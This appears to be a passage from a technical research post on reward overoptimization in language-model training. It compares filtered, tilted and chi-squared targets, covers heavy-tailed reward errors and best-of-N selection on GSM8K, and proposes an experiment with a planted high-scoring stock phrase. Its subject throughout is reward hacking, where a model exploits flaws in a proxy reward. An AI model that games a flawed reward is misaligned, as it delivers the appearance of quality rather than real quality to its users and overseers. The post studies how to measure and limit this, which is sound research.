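A filtered target that keeps only outputs with a reward above t always exists, but it can fail in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the outputs that pass falls back to the base model's average as t rises. For example, suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Outputs with a reward above 10 then have an average quality of about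 0.31, and those above 100 only about 0.03. If the error is independent but light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, a stricter filter or a weaker KL penalty raises average quality without limit.

Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails, although one plot for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by 13 nats, a very small gain for that much divergence. Clipping rewards to a fixed range rules out the infinite case, but it can introduce a new error when the true value is heavy-tailed, as with stock trading profits.

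Overoptimization can happen without heavy tails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) summarizes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who defined a "real" reward and optimized a simpler proxy for it. As the model moved away from the base model, the real reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in such cases the reward model's errors are not independent of the text's quality, because texts that a reward model overrates may have features that people dislike.

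### How much weight a target gives to one error

When rewards are bounded, the tilted target exists, but a few errors can still dominate it. Suppose bad outputs have a total base probability of one in a million and wrongly receive a reward of 3, while every other output has a reward of 1. The table shows the bad outputs' share of each target. It includes the chi-squared penalty from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, whose optimum is a(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

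| Target | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes any reward of at least 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Optimum with chi-squared penalty | 0.0005% | 0.002% |
| Tilted target, from penalty KL(π‖a) | 0.005% | 99.8% |
| Optimum with penalty KL(a‖π) | 75% | 95% |

The filter raises the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the size of a reward error doesn't matter once an output has passed. With the chi-squared penalty, probability grows in proportion to how far the reward exceeds λ, and with the usual penalty it grows exponentially with the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the penalty KL(a‖π) has the same optimum as the usual penalty with a transformed reward, −β log(Λ − r) plus a constant. This function rises steeply as r approaches Λ, which lies just above the highest reward, so the top-scoring outputs gain most.

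A given β does not represent the same strength for each penalty, so the columns do not give a general ranking. The cautious targets can also miss real gains. If the rare outputs had really deserved a reward of 3, the filter and the chi-squared penalty would have given up almost all of that benefit.

### Advantages and limits of a fixed target

Distribution matching can limit how far a model exploits an error in the reward. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, in 100 equally common wordings, and 1% of the time gives a stock answer that the verifier wrongly accepts. A model that matches the filtered target gives the stock answer about 5% of the time. Plain reward maximization allows a model to give only the stock answer, since that earns the full reward. Training may even produce such a model, because the stock answer is five times as common as any single correct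 wording, and the more common of two equally rewarded answers tends to gain probability faster.

A model that gives the stock answer 99% of the time has a forward KL of 4.2 from the filtered target and a reverse KL of 3.0. Both directions penalize this concentration heavily, so having an explicit target provides much of the protection.

A fixed target also gives training a stopping point. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty as training toward the current model's own correct answers. An ideal update would keep those answers in their old proportions, but updates from samples are noisy, and the changes carry over into the next target. For the simpler case of a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered samples, they prove that this noise lowers entropy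 on average, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. The tilted target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning is also fixed, so this advantage is not unique to forward KL. The stopping point is not necessarily a good one, either. If real quality peaks before the model reaches a flawed target, a training method that fits the target poorly may look more robust than one that fits it well.

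Developers can inspect a filtered target before training. In the rare-property example, about 22 of 20,000 base-model samples would pass the filter, and a person reading those 22 would find only about two genuine. Inspection is less reliable for a tilted target. In the table above, bad outputs account for 99.8% of the tilted target's probability at β = 0.1, but 20,000 base-model samples would have only a 2% chance of containing one. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that stating the target openly can promote accountability, and this seems right even for targets that are hard to sample.

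Forward KL penalizes a model only slightly for producing a small share of forbidden outputs, and Kruszewski and colleagues concede that this could matter more outside theorem proving. If a model answers a million requests a day and 0.1% of its answers are forbidden, these failures add only 0.001 to its forward KL from the filtered target but amount to 1,000 violations a day. Filtering the model's answers removes these violations but doesn't correct errors in the target itself.

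Stroebl and colleagues measured the harm from such target errors by giving correct programs a value of 1, wrong programs that passed (false positives) a negative value, and no answer a value of 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best limit on attempts was often five or fewer, because the problems that needed more attempts also produced more false positives. For some weak models, it was best to make no attempts when the penalty for a false positive exceeded the value of a correct program. In the rare-property example, returning nothing is better than returning a filtered output once the penalty for a false positive exceeds a tenth of the value of a true positive.

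### Reward hacking in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection takes the highest-scoring of N base-model answers, so it can exploit a flawed reward without any training. For this method, Huang and colleagues bound the loss in true reward, up to a constant, by

R C log(R/ε)/N + ε√N

where R is the largest possible reward and, as before, C is the coverage coefficient and ε the reward model's error. The first term shrinks as N grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because they are also more likely to include a bad answer with a very inflated score. They prove that losses of about ε√N really occur on some problems.

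If the answer is instead chosen at random from those that pass a fixed test, Iyengar's formula shows that the chance of returning a correct answer to a single question rises with N, then levels off at the fraction of passing answers that are correct.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N (N = 8,192) with their sampler for the chi-squared target. Each comparison used the same reward model for both methods. The table shows the percentage change in final-answer accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, relative to the base model.

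| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, chi-squared | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −12.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 63.7 | 53.2 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N made both language models worse than no selection, and the chi-squared sampler avoided this drop. With Armo-RM, the largest, Mistral-7B scored about 10 points lower with the more cautious chi-squared sampler. The results somewhat favour the chi-squared sampler, because the comparison uses the best β for each case but keeps N fixed at a large value. When N was also tuned, the two methods performed similarly.

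These results support changing the target when the reward model is weak. They are not evidence for or against forward KL, since neither method trains a model to fit a distribution.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here trains models towards the same flawed target with different divergences and then scores them by a better reward or by human judgement. Go and colleagues held the target fixed but measured success mainly by distance from it. Kruszewski and colleagues used Lean, which does not accept wrong proofs, so their reward could not favour them.

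Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy. It occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. They trained policies on flawed rewards in traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar regulation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and scored them by the true reward. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to their strength than KL penalties and often led to a higher true reward. But changing the penalty changes the target, so these results provide little evidence about how to fit a given target. The same limitation applies to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), which analyses a family of penalties.

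Another approach is to correct the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar responses. Adding a KL penalty greatly improved results when training against the ordinary reward model but worsened them with the pessimistic one. This suggests that the penalty usually helps partly by compensating for target error.

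A direct test of forward KL could follow the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton:

1. Choose a trusted reward, from a strong reward model or from people, and train a weaker proxy on a limited number of its labels.
2. Build one explicit target from the proxy and the base model, and keep it fixed.
3. Train copies of the base model towards that target with forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, using several random seeds and equally thorough tuning.
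4. Draw samples from the target itself by rejection, on a task where this is affordable.
5. Score all the outputs with the trusted reward throughout training, and compare models at equal proxy reward as well as at the end.

The samples from step 4 would measure target error alone, and the gap between them and each trained model's samples would show the effect of fitting error. It would help to repeat the experiment with proxies of different quality. Researchers could also plant a known flaw, such as a stock phrase that always scores well, and count how often each model uses it. If forward KL itself offers protection, models trained with it should use the phrase less often than the others at the same proxy reward. If these models do better only while still far from the target, stopping the other methods earlier might work just as well.
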